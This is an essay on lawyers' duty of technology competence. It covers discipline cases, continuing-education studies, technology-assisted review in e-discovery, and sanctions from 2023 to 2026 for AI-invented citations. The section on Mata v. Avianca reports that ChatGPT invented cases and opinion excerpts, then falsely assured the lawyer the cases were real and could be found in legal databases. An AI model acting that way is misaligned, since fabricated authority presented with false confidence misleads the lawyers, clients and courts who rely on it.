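In *James v. National Financial* (2014), a lawyer before a Delaware court blamed his discovery failures on his lack of technical skill. According to Rosenof, he broke two discovery orders by handing over inaccurate information. He knew what he had to produce but did not select all the required fields when he exported it from a software system to a spreadsheet. The court held that technological incompetence does not excuse misconduct in discovery and cited Delaware's version of Comment 8. It added, borrowing from Maute's article, that lawyers who cannot master the technology their practice needs should hire colleagues or consultants who can.

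Comment 8 probably made little difference in this case, though it gave the Delaware court a convenient authority for rejecting the excuse. Courts could punish breaches of discovery orders long before 2012, and judges in the e-discovery cases of the previous decade had shown little patience with lawyers who did not understand their clients' computers. Maute had expected the wording to matter less in discipline than in civil suits over costly mistakes, where courts may use the ethics rules to define what a lawyer owes a client.

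### Few lawyers faced discipline

Rosenof worried that such an open-ended standard could expose lawyers to career-ending discipline for failing to keep up with fast-moving technology. Maute had predicted that regulators would be cautious. The cases in their articles, and in those by Perlman and Johnson, support Maute's prediction. The articles describe only four disciplinary cases based at least partly on a lawyer's failure to handle or use technology, though none of the four writers attempted a full count, so there are probably others.

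| Case | What went wrong | Outcome | Year the state adopted the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, Kansas, 2008 | Tried to file a bankruptcy case on paper when the court required electronic filing | Three-month suspension | 2014 |
| Reisman, Massachusetts, 2013 | Did not check what electronic evidence a client planned to delete | Public reprimand | 2015 |
| Wright, Iowa, 2013 | Raised money from clients for a fake Nigerian inheritance | Discipline, with criticism for not searching the internet | 2015 |
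| Valenti, Ohio, 2021 | Filed late and scheduled a deposition on the day of a court hearing | Board recommended a six-month suspension, on hold if she met conditions such as a course | 2015 |

Three of the four cases came before the state had adopted the comment, so the authorities decided them without it. Rosenof points out that the fourth, Valenti, is the weakest example because a lawyer can keep track of deadlines in a paper diary. Rosenof also describes an Illinois lawyer who lost his licence for five months after posting a video of an undercover drug operation online. He knew how to use YouTube well enough, but he thought the video showed police planting drugs on his client when it showed the client supplying them, and he had not properly explained to his client the risks of posting it.

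No lawyer in the four cases trusted a tool that gave a wrong answer. Harris and Wright failed to use a tool, and Reisman failed to ask a question. A regulator can spot failures like these after the fact without judging whether a reasonable lawyer would have recognised a subtle error in a machine's output.

The threshold for discipline also keeps the number of cases low. Under the California rule in force in 2015, a lawyer had to fail intentionally, recklessly or repeatedly, so malpractice alone was not enough. The ethics committee declined to say whether its hypothetical lawyer, who gave away his client's product secrets, had met that threshold. Other states set different thresholds, and Kansas suspended Harris over a filing method. Still, a lawyer who had read these cases in 2022 would have had little reason to fear losing a licence for careless use of software.

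### An hour of training a year

Rosenof proposed deleting the technology wording from Comment 8 and requiring courses instead. A few states had already started to require them. According to Hoddinott (2019), Florida became the first in 2016, with three hours of continuing legal education (CLE) on technology. Johnson notes that Florida lawyers must complete 33 hours of courses every three years, so technology takes up about one hour a year. North Carolina followed in 2019, also with one hour a year.

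One hour of training can cover little, and lawyers have had to choose the topics themselves. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, notes that no state has published a list of technologies that lawyers must master. A lawyer could presumably meet the requirement with a course on data security while using research software that the course does not cover.

Outside the two states, training depended largely on the employer. *Taking on the Ethical Obligation of Technology Competency in the Academy* (de Perio Wittman and Brown, 2023) cites a 2020 ABA survey in which 82% of respondents thought training on their firm's technology was important, but only 59% said it was available, down from 60% the year before. Among lawyers who practised alone, 27% had access. These lawyers also have no colleague to read a draft before it goes out, so they seem to need the training most.

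The best-known direct test of lawyers' skills was run by a client. Casey Flaherty, a lawyer at Kia's American company, tested law firms that wanted the carmaker's business on ordinary tools such as word processors and spreadsheets. Perlman reports that tasks which should have taken an hour took the firms' lawyers five hours on average. Firms had to cut their fees until they passed, which gave them a financial reason to improve. But the test mainly measured efficiency, and a lawyer who formats a contract quickly may still overlook a mistake in it. Few clients can run such a test.

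### Whether courses make lawyers better

There is little good evidence on whether general CLE works, even though states had required it for decades before anyone thought of a technology hour. Ziegler and Kuhn complained in *Is MCLE A Good Thing* that the two sides had argued over mandatory courses with little statistical support, so they examined records of lawyer discipline in states that had recently introduced a mandate. Schein (2020) uses the same kind of measure and argues that mandatory CLE does not reduce discipline.

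Discipline rates are a poor measure of competence, as the California opinion shows. If authorities do not punish ordinary negligence, a course could make thousands of lawyers more careful without changing how many are disciplined. Discipline could also fall because a course reminded lawyers not to mix clients' money with their own, even if their skills did not improve.

The legal scholar Rima Sirota found no evidence that mandatory CLE improves competence, and contrasted law with medicine. Doctors must take courses too, but medical researchers studied which kinds worked, and the courses moved away from lectures as a result. Legal educators have had little comparable research. Some legal courses may still work well, particularly those that make lawyers practise a task, but Sirota's finding gives no reason to assume that an hour-long lecture will change how a lawyer works.

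The most informative study of mandatory CLE is a 2025 working paper by Kyle Rozema, a law professor at Northwestern University. As ABA Journal's *Do CLE requirements affect bar size* explains, Rozema used data from 1970 to 2019 to compare what happened before and after states introduced their requirements. This approach has an advantage over comparing states with and without a mandate, which may differ in many other ways. It can still mislead if a state tightened its supervision of lawyers at about the same time.

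Lawyers were 5% less likely to face discipline in the year after they had to show that they had completed their courses. If 400 of every 100,000 lawyers would otherwise face discipline in a year (an invented figure), 20 fewer would. In the paper's conclusion, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *How Do Continuing Education Requirements Affect A Workforce*, Rozema describes the deadlines' effect on misconduct as modest and short-term. He found no evidence that consumers complained less after a state adopted CLE. Overall, he saw "some weak evidence" of a modest gain in quality.

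Even that gain might not come from learning. Rozema found that the deadlines also pushed higher-risk lawyers out of the profession at higher rates, which would raise average quality even if nobody who stayed had improved. The requirements cut the number of licensed lawyers in a state by 5%, mostly people who did not practise there full-time. The burden appeared to fall more heavily on rural and solo lawyers, whose clients have fewer alternatives. Rozema also notes that compulsory courses may displace training that would have suited a lawyer better.

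Rozema studied CLE in general, so his results are weak evidence about the technology hour. But a similar method would suit Comment 8, because states adopted it in different years and ten have not adopted it. Johnson wrote in 2020 that the comment's effect on lawyers' skills was still unknown. To measure that effect, a researcher would need data on lawyers' skills from before and after adoption, such as scores on a test like Flaherty's, but the states did not collect any.

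## How the handling of electronic evidence had changed by 2022, and why

By 2022 a company facing a large lawsuit had much better ways to preserve and search its e-mail than UBS or Morgan Stanley had used in the early 2000s. Specialists did much of the work, software ranked the documents, and the two sides could agree in writing how to run the search. It is less clear how many lawsuits benefited, or whether ordinary lawyers understood electronic evidence any better. Nobody seems to have tracked what share of the relevant documents reached the other side in ordinary cases.

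### Specialists and written agreements

E-discovery had become a trade of its own. Vendors copied clients' data and ran the search software, and document-review companies supplied lawyers to read the results. Some large companies employed their own experts. Exterro's *2017 Federal Judges Survey* (2017), for example, includes commentary from the director of e-discovery at UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer.

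The trade also had a professional body, the Association of Certified E-Discovery Specialists (ACEDS). In ACEDS's *The Increasing Promise of Technology-Assisted Review*, a practitioner describes a 2019 matter that began with nine million documents. The team cut them to 2.5 million with broad keyword searches, then used software that learned from the reviewers' decisions. The practitioner's first big case with such software had still required two rooms of Korean-speaking lawyers.

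In a 2009 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, opposing parties had already conferred to plan discovery in more than 80% of the cases that had any. In larger cases they began to add a detailed written protocol, which sets out whose files each side will search, by what method, and in what format it will hand over the results. A judge may turn the protocol into an order. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2020) issued one under which the parties would agree on reasonable limits to what they had to preserve. With a protocol, the opponent has a chance to object before evidence disappears, and the judge can enforce more definite terms than a general duty to be competent.

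### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is software that sorts documents by likely relevance after learning from examples that people have labelled. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, wrote what appears to be the first court opinion approving it. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations business, MSL, for sex discrimination. The two sides accepted that MSL could use TAR on about three million documents, but they disagreed about how. Under the protocol that Peck approved, the work went as follows:

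1. MSL's lawyers drew a random sample of 2,399 documents from the whole e-mail collection and labelled each one relevant or not relevant.
2. They added documents that they chose by judgment, the top 50 results from various keyword searches, and about 4,000 documents that they found with keywords from the plaintiffs. All these labelled documents formed the "seed set".
3. The software learned from the seed set and scored the other documents from 0 to 100 for likely relevance.
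4. The lawyers labelled at least 500 more documents, and the software adjusted its scores. They would repeat this for seven rounds.
5. Finally, they would check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had discarded, to see whether it had missed anything important.

Senior lawyers labelled the seed set, although the most junior lawyers usually review documents. A mistake in labelling a seed document matters more than a mistake in ordinary review because the software may repeat it across thousands of other documents.

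MSL had wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 top-scoring documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and would not fix a cut-off until the results showed how many relevant documents fell below it. He also expected MSL to show the plaintiffs the documents it had used for training, including the irrelevant ones, unless they were privileged. Otherwise the plaintiffs could not tell whether MSL had trained the software badly.

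The plaintiffs' own vendor thought TAR worked better than most alternatives but wanted proof that it would work in this case. Peck agreed to order more rounds if the software was still "doing weird things" after the seventh. The plaintiffs objected to the protocol anyway, but *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that the district judge upheld Peck's orders in April 2012.

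Four months before the opinion, Peck had published an article in which he recommended TAR and observed that many lawyers were waiting for a judge to approve it. His opinion gave that approval, but it did not require TAR in every case or endorse a particular product.

### Measuring what a search missed

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a search returns. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant, and the software returns 12,000 documents.

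| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Discarded | 2,000 | 86,000 | 88,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Precision is 8,000 out of 12,000, or about 67%. Low precision wastes the reviewers' time, and low recall deprives the opponent of evidence.

In a real case nobody knows that there are 10,000 relevant documents, so the lawyers have to estimate how many the software missed, which they can do by reading a random sample of the discards. Here 2,000 of the 88,000 discarded documents are relevant, about 2.3%, so a sample of 2,400 should contain about 55 relevant ones. If the lawyers find 55, they can estimate, allowing for chance, that the software missed between roughly 1,500 and 2,500 documents. If they have also read the 12,000 returned documents and found 8,000 relevant ones, they can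 estimate recall at between about 76% and 84%.

The percentage of relevant documents among the discards can be misleading on its own. If the software had found only 1,000 relevant documents and missed the same 2,000, the sample would still show about 2.3%, but recall would be just 33%.

Sampling partly solves the problem of omissions. Reviewers redo a small part of the search and use the results to estimate the rest. Williams points out that this method depends on a closed set of documents, which AI-drafted text does not have.

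But the estimate covers only the documents in the collection. If another 5,000 relevant messages were in accounts that nobody copied, the search in the example would have found 8,000 of 15,000, or 53%, but the estimate would still be 80%. Keyword searches that shrink a collection before TAR begins, as in the 2019 matter, create the same risk unless someone also samples the documents they removed. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs wanted to compare their jobs with those of seven male colleagues, but Peck left the men's e-mails out of the search, so no sample of the discards could show what those e-mails contained.

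### Software against human reviewers

The earlier research collected in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) gave little support to many lawyers' assumption that the safest method was to have a person read every document. In one study, two teams of professional reviewers separately read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them marked relevant.

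People are also poor judges of how much a search has missed. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, skilled paralegals used keyword searches to find documents for a legal dispute and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so they saw no reason to suspect that they had missed so many.

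Grossman and Cormack compared software with people directly. Their data came from a 2009 exercise sponsored by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The organisers supplied 836,165 e-mails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, along with an invented lawsuit and seven requests for documents. Teams could combine software and human effort as they liked. Law students and professional reviewers separately read and labelled samples of about 7,000 documents, and a senior lawyer decided any labels that the teams appealed.

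Grossman and Cormack then compared the two kinds of review on five of the requests, using the samples to estimate how well the human reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| Average over five requests | Technology-assisted review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in precision was much too large to be chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports the claim that TAR found about as much relevant material as people did, with much less irrelevant material, but it doesn't establish that TAR found more. TAR also took much less labour, because people had to read only 1.9% of the collection on average. The University of Waterloo team spent about 30 hours on each request. Its reviewers took 22 seconds a document in the first phase, and at that rate reading everything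 would have taken about 5,100 hours.

The human reviewers' results varied widely around these averages. On a request about the company's financial forecasts, professionals found 25% of the relevant documents, while Waterloo found 87%. On a request about fantasy football and gambling, the two methods did about equally well.

Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged only 4% to be debatable. In 65% of cases the reviewer had made a plain mistake. For example, one request was about destroying documents, and a reviewer rejected an e-mail in which someone planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. The reviewer didn't need to know more about technology or law to see that the e-mail was relevant. Grossman and Cormack list tiredness and inattention among the possible causes.

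The study has two obvious weaknesses. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and he and Grossman covered only two of the eleven teams, which they chose as the most likely to show an advantage for TAR. The gap in precision remained after they corrected their statistics for this selection. Even so, the results show what experts can achieve with TAR, and a typical vendor might do worse. Grossman and Cormack warn that not all technology-assisted reviews are equally good, and that both successful teams relied heavily on human judgment.

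Courts took notice. According to Grossman and Cormack, in *Selected Court Citations*, Peck cited the article when he wrote that a review method should offer higher recall and precision than the alternatives at a cost in proportion to the case. (He had also commented on a draft of it.)

Ten years after the study, many people in the field still weren't measuring whether their methods worked. Grossman and Cormack (2021) complained that people used search terms nobody had shown to be necessary or effective, and that products labelled AI or TAR were marketed with "pseudo-science".

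### What judges thought of the lawyers

If lawyers themselves had become more competent, judges might have noticed. The best-known surveys of federal judges seem at first to show a large improvement. LegalTech News' *In new survey from Exterro, EDRM, and BDO, judges say attorney education* (2018) reports that 23% of judges agreed in 2018 that the typical lawyer had the legal and technical knowledge to advise clients on e-discovery. In 2019, 56% agreed that lawyers appearing before them had shown adequate knowledge and expertise. Exterro, the software vendor that ran both surveys with partners, called this a "significant improvement".

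The 2018 and 2019 answers are not comparable because, as LawNext points out, the 2018 question was specifically about technical knowledge and the 2019 question was not. A judge who thought that lawyers knew the discovery rules well but the technology badly could have answered no in 2018 and yes in 2019 without changing their mind.

The 2018 survey also covered only 30 judges, so the 23% represents seven people. Even if Exterro had picked the judges at random, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 12% to 41%. The 2019 survey covered 264 sitting and retired judges and is more informative, but its larger sample doesn't make the comparison with 2018 reliable. Exterro also sells e-discovery software, so it has a commercial interest in how lawyers see the subject.

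Earlier surveys make a steady trend look even less likely. The 2017 round covered 22 judges, as did the 2015 round described in *What the judges think* (Miller and Miller, 2015). *Are Attorneys Falling Behind When It Comes to E-Discovery?* (Metcalf) reports on another early survey, in which 68% of judges "somewhat agreed" that lawyers knew enough. If these numbers formed a series, competence would have fallen from 68% to 23% and then more than doubled in a year.

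Taken alone, the 2019 survey suggests that the quality of lawyers varied a good deal. Bloomberg Law reports that almost three-quarters of the judges had used warnings or extra conferences to sort out e-discovery problems more than once in the past year. Only 13% had imposed a sanction. One judge described a top tier of lawyers who resolved these issues themselves, a second tier who occasionally needed help, and a third who "don't know what they're doing (or don't care)".

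Judges may also have trouble assessing the technical side of a lawyer's work. Only 30% were satisfied with their own knowledge of e-discovery, and judges usually see only the disputes that the parties bring to court.

### A softer rule on lost evidence

A change in the law in 2015 makes sanctions before and after it harder to compare, though sanctions might seem a more objective measure than opinions. Until then, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence could justify an adverse inference instruction. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists five that had accepted negligence as enough in at least some circumstances, including the court that decided *Residential Funding*. Companies that operated nationally had to plan for the strictest court, which encouraged them to keep far too much data.

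The new version of Rule 37(e) took effect on 1 December 2015 and applies only to electronic information. A judge must first decide whether the party should have preserved the information, whether it lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps, and whether further discovery can restore or replace it. If the information cannot be restored or replaced and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These can include barring some of the careless party's evidence or letting the jury hear about the loss.

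A judge may impose the harshest measures only if the party acted with "intent to deprive" the opponent of the information. These measures are presuming that the lost information was unfavourable, instructing a jury that it may or must presume so, dismissing the case and entering a default judgment. Gross negligence is not enough to justify them. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) suggests that the new rule might have barred the jury instruction in *Zubulake*, where UBS employees had deleted e-mails wilfully. To give that instruction now, the judge would have to find that the employees deleted the e-mails to keep them from Zubulake.

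A fall in sanctions after 2015 is therefore a poor measure of how well people were preserving evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 15 of 100 motions involve deliberate concealment and 45 involve carelessness. A court that once gave adverse inference instructions in all 60 of these cases could now give them in only 15, even though the parties had behaved as before.

The usual source for the fall is a vendor, Logikcull. Its *Spoliation Sanctions Are Increasingly Difficult to Obtain* reports that courts granted, at least in part, 60% to 63% of spoliation motions between 2010 and 2014 but only 36% in 2018. These figures may be unreliable, since the same page states both that courts deny three out of four motions and that they denied 64% outright in 2018. The grant rate had also already dropped to 45% in 2015, when the new rule was in force for only one month, so either something else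 caused that drop or the figures are noisy. Lee's docket study found a rate of 34% under the old law, close to Logikcull's figure for 2018, so the rate may depend as much on the method of counting as on the year.

*Dealing with Prejudice* (Allman, 2020) describes courts moving away from severe sanctions for carelessly losing electronic evidence and towards letting juries hear about the loss and weigh it with the other evidence. Some critics had predicted that a more lenient rule would lead companies to preserve less. Allman found no evidence of this, and cites a colleague at a large corporation who said that better technology had made preservation much more accurate. But Allman had argued for a uniform federal standard since 2001, and one colleague's impression can't show what companies in general were doing.

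Many judges didn't apply the new rule. *Amended Rule 37(e)* counts about 100 district court opinions that applied or mentioned it in roughly the first year and a half, and more than 60 decisions that ignored it, often without explanation. Pierce (2019), in *Righting the Ship*, found that a "surprising number" of courts were still ignoring the rule and that others had misread it. This shows that judges, too, can fail to keep up with changes in their field. It also means that sanctions figures after 2015 mix cases decided under two different standards.

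### Old failures in an expensive case

Johnston (2021), in *DR Distributors, LLC v. 21 Century Smoking, Inc*, sanctioned a client and his former lawyers for mistakes much like those in *Zubulake*. Two sellers of electronic cigarettes were fighting over similar trademarks in a federal court in Illinois. The defendants were 21 Century Smoking and its owner, Brent Duke. When Johnston took over the case in 2014, he asked whether the lawyers had issued litigation holds. Nobody told him that the defence had never issued a written one.

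Later that year the defence hired a vendor, which copied the hard drives of four computers. Duke had told his lawyers that these held everything relevant. But he also used Yahoo chat and GoDaddy e-mail, which stored messages online, and the defence failed to preserve some of those messages. In 2018 the defence identified 15,000 pages of relevant documents that it had not handed over. One of Duke's lawyers then told the court that Yahoo's chat and e-mail were the same program, but Johnston went to Yahoo's homepage and showed that they were separate.

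Duke testified that he hadn't explained to his lawyers the difference between online and local storage because it was "kind of" common sense. As with the "archive" at UBS, the lawyers could have avoided much of the trouble by asking the client a few specific questions about where he kept his messages.

According to the law firm Sidley, Johnston also criticised the lawyers for letting the defendants collect their own evidence, and considered a litigation hold poor if it fails to tell the client to turn off automatic deletion. Another firm, Reed Smith, reports that the lawyers had left an inexperienced associate to handle the collection without proper guidance.

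Johnston required the lawyers to have a "reasonable understanding" of electronic evidence, not expertise, by the standards of 2012 to 2015, and suggested that some curiosity would have helped. He ordered the defendants to run a proper search at their own expense, barred them from using evidence they had disclosed too late, and split the other side's legal fees equally between Duke and two of the lawyers. All but one of the former defence lawyers also had to take eight hours of courses on electronic evidence and certify that they had read his 256-page order. Reed Smith reports that he set the award at more than $2.5 million in October 2022.

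The case also shows that careless lawyers could still face very large financial penalties after Rule 37(e) changed in 2015. According to the summary *DR Distributors v. 21 Century Smoking, Inc. (N.D. Ill. 2021)*, Johnston declined to find an intent to deprive the other side of the lost messages. He could still let the jury hear about the loss, and he based much of the penalty on other rules, including the certification duty in Rule 26(g).

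One case can't show how common such failures were in 2021, and most of the mistakes dated from several years earlier. But the lawyers still misunderstood Yahoo chat when they testified in 2019, seven years after the ABA amended Comment 8.

### What probably caused the improvement

There is little evidence that individual lawyers became more competent. The surveys can't establish a trend, and nobody tested lawyers' skills over time. Lawyers' judgment still mattered, since senior lawyers trained the software in *Da Silva Moore*, but they contributed their understanding of the dispute and could leave the statistics and the software to others.

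Specialists explain the change better, because they brought knowledge that most lawyers never acquired. Their help still depends on what the lawyer asks them to do. Duke's side had a vendor competent enough to copy four hard drives, but the missing messages were elsewhere. A specialist asked to do a broader search, including an interview with Duke, might well have found them.

Measurement has the strongest research behind it. Blair and Maron's paralegals felt confident in their searches when they had found only 20% of the relevant documents. They could have discovered this by checking a random sample of the documents they had not retrieved. Sampling also counters inattention, which a course on technology would probably not cure. But few rules required measurement, and Grossman and Cormack's later complaints suggest that many lawyers and vendors did not do it.

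Much of the pressure came from opposing parties. Their contractors had exposed the missing e-mails in *Residential Funding* and the faulty searches in *Coleman*, and the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* could inspect the training documents before the search was finished. An opponent has more reason to look for omissions than the lawyer who ran the search. But checking by an opponent is slow and expensive when the other side conceals or misunderstands its records. DR Distributors had paid its lawyers more than $800,000 over the missing evidence before the sanctions hearing began.

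The more lenient law explains some of the fall in severe sanctions, but it could not by itself make searches more complete. It may have helped indirectly if companies that were less afraid of losing data by accident stopped keeping data they didn't need and so had less to search.

The most plausible explanation is that specialists, measurement and a watchful opponent together improved the handling of electronic evidence, mainly in large cases. Nobody has separated their effects, which would be hard because the same well-funded lawsuits tend to have all three. Cost is one reason to doubt that smaller cases gained as much. The sample needed to check the discarded documents is nearly the same size whether the collection holds 100,000 documents or three million. At MSL's estimate of $5 a document, reading a sample of 2,399 costs about $12,000. That is trivial in a dispute like *DR Distributors*,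 which the parties valued at eight figures, but it is 12% of the amount at stake in a $100,000 case.

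## 2023 to 2026: sanctions for citations invented by AI

A fabricated citation is much easier to catch than a missing e-mail. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two, without knowing how AI works. Yet since 2023 American judges have written about invented cases, quotations and holdings in hundreds of filings by lawyers, including one who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI.

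### Mata v. Avianca

The first high-profile case, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), was *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata said that a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss his suit because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability, gives passengers only two years to sue. Mata's lawyers had to argue that he had sued in time. Their firm's research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, as Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. So one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for the research.

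The chatbot supplied decisions that supported the argument, with plausible names, courts and quotations. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, and neither lawyer verified the cases. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026), Rodriguez's law review article on AI and Rule 11, counts nine that did not exist.

Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge, Kevin Castel, could find the cases, and Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts, also written by ChatGPT, some of which carried the names of real federal judges. When Castel asked the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, he learned that the decision was not authentic.

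According to Castel's opinion, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. When he asked whether the other cases it had given him were fake, it said they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

So Schwartz did check the cases, but with the chatbot that had invented them. A chatbot answers "is this case real?" in the same way as it wrote the case, so a yes adds almost no evidence that the case exists. A lawyer who understood this would have known not to rely on the answer, and in that sense the duty of technology competence fits *Mata* well. But Schwartz could have avoided the error without understanding language models, by following the old habit of reading a case before citing it.

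On 22 June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Federal judges in New York must find bad faith when they raise Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative, and Castel found it in the lawyers' "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

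In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer three nonexistent cases. The lawyer put them in a motion because he assumed that a respected colleague had found them. Another New York judge thought this was extreme carelessness at most, and so imposed no sanction.

Castel dismissed Mata's claim on the same day because he had filed it too late. Rodriguez points out that the lawyers had a real argument to make. The appeals court in New York had not decided whether a bankruptcy can pause the treaty's two-year deadline, and courts in a few countries have allowed exceptions to it. Most courts enforce the deadline strictly, though, so Mata would have struggled to prove in a malpractice suit that the invented cases caused him any loss.

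News of the case spread widely. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about Charlotin's database, Willison (2025) recalls his "naive" hope in 2023 that the story would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against the same mistake.

### What the ABA told lawyers to do

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first guidance on generative AI (GAI). The opinion, which is not binding, applies existing duties such as competence, candour and supervision to AI tools and creates no new ones. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts. They must also check its output, and the right amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Managers of law firms must set clear policies on the use of AI.

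In the committee's example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts does not necessarily have to read every contract if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This resembles the sampling used in technology-assisted review and has similar limits. If 30 test summaries contain no errors, the tool's true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The test also provides little evidence about the tool's accuracy on contracts that differ from those tested.

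Courts have left lawyers much less room for judgment about citations. In *Park v. Kim*, six months before the opinion, the federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a California lawyer argued that he had trusted Lexis+ AI, a product of a leading legal research company. The judge answered that good-faith use of a reputable tool "is no excuse". In April 2026, a federal appeals court took the same view of a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a rival product from Westlaw's owner.

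A sliding scale also fails when the lawyer is wrong about the tool. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm came to cite nonexistent authorities in eight filings. The lawyer responsible said she believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but it did neither. If she had been right, checking less would have been a fairly sensible reading of Opinion 512. Her mistake was a failure of technology competence in the strict sense, but she could have made up for it by looking up the cases.

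### The largest penalties grew, but the typical one stayed small

By 2025 some judges had decided that fines like the one in *Mata* were not working. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, lawyers from Butler Snow, a firm with more than 100 lawyers, were defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner. They filed two motions with citations from ChatGPT that nobody had checked. In July 2025 federal judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

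The largest sums come from orders to pay the other side's legal fees. In the Florida dispute *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 for the time his opponents spent answering AI-tainted filings in four related cases. The record for an American lawyer is $110,204.38, from orders in December 2025 and March 2026 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. That figure comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which recounted Charlotin's entries in October 2026.

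Other judges have gone beyond financial penalties. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that another judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in a Massachusetts insurance case.

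These orders are unusual. Vaquill found 587 entries involving American lawyers, of which only 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000, less than Castel ordered in *Mata*. Only 69 entries, or about one in eight, recorded $5,000 or more. Charlotin's data lists a professional sanction in 116 entries. Small fines were still common late in the period. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware fined two lawyers $3,000 over a brief from the year before, and spared a local colleague who had received the brief at the last minute.

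The severity of a penalty seems to depend less on the original failure to check than on what the lawyer did once someone noticed.

| Case | What the lawyer did after the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, New York, 2023 | Filed ChatGPT's copies of the invented cases | $5,000, and letters to the client and judges |
| *Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Found the error before a hearing, kept quiet, then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days |
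| *Cohen*, New York, 2024 | Explained that he had trusted a colleague's research | None |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon, 2025 and 2026 | Deleted the invented cases but kept the claims they supported | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, federal appeals court, February 2026 | Was not forthcoming, in the court's view | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, federal appeals court, June 2026 | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from that court |
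| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, November 2026 | Removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases | $2,500 |

The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that they would probably, or might, have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open with them. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge sitting in Delaware, declined to punish a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, partly because he understood how serious this was. She warned that further AI mistakes in the case might bring sanctions. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over at least 46 AI errors, according to *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* (Law360 Pulse).

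Rewarding candour makes sense because an error does less damage if the lawyer admits it at once. But it also weakens the incentive to check citations before filing, because lawyers know that a prompt apology will probably limit the penalty to a warning or a small fine.

### Ohio's indefinite suspension

The harshest discipline so far came on 24 November 2026, when the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, for citing fake AI-generated cases and for other ethics violations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she sued the city of Cleveland on behalf of a security company and cited four cases that did not exist. The city pointed this out about two weeks after she filed the brief.

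A federal judge gave Wilson until September 2025 to produce the four cases or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases, which had different dates or courts, or slightly different names. She did not say that she had used AI, or concede that she could not find the originals, until the judge asked whether she had used it. The judge fined her $7,500. Wilson agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

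The AI citations arose in one of the five client matters in the disciplinary complaint. Wilson also owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, most of it a $625,000 malpractice award to a couple she had represented in a dispute over a roof. The suspension therefore doesn't show what penalty a lawyer would now receive for four invented cases alone. The unpaid fine matters more for deterrence, since a fine that the court can't collect costs the lawyer nothing. The New York lawyer who owed $39,000 had also given his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

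### Counting the cases

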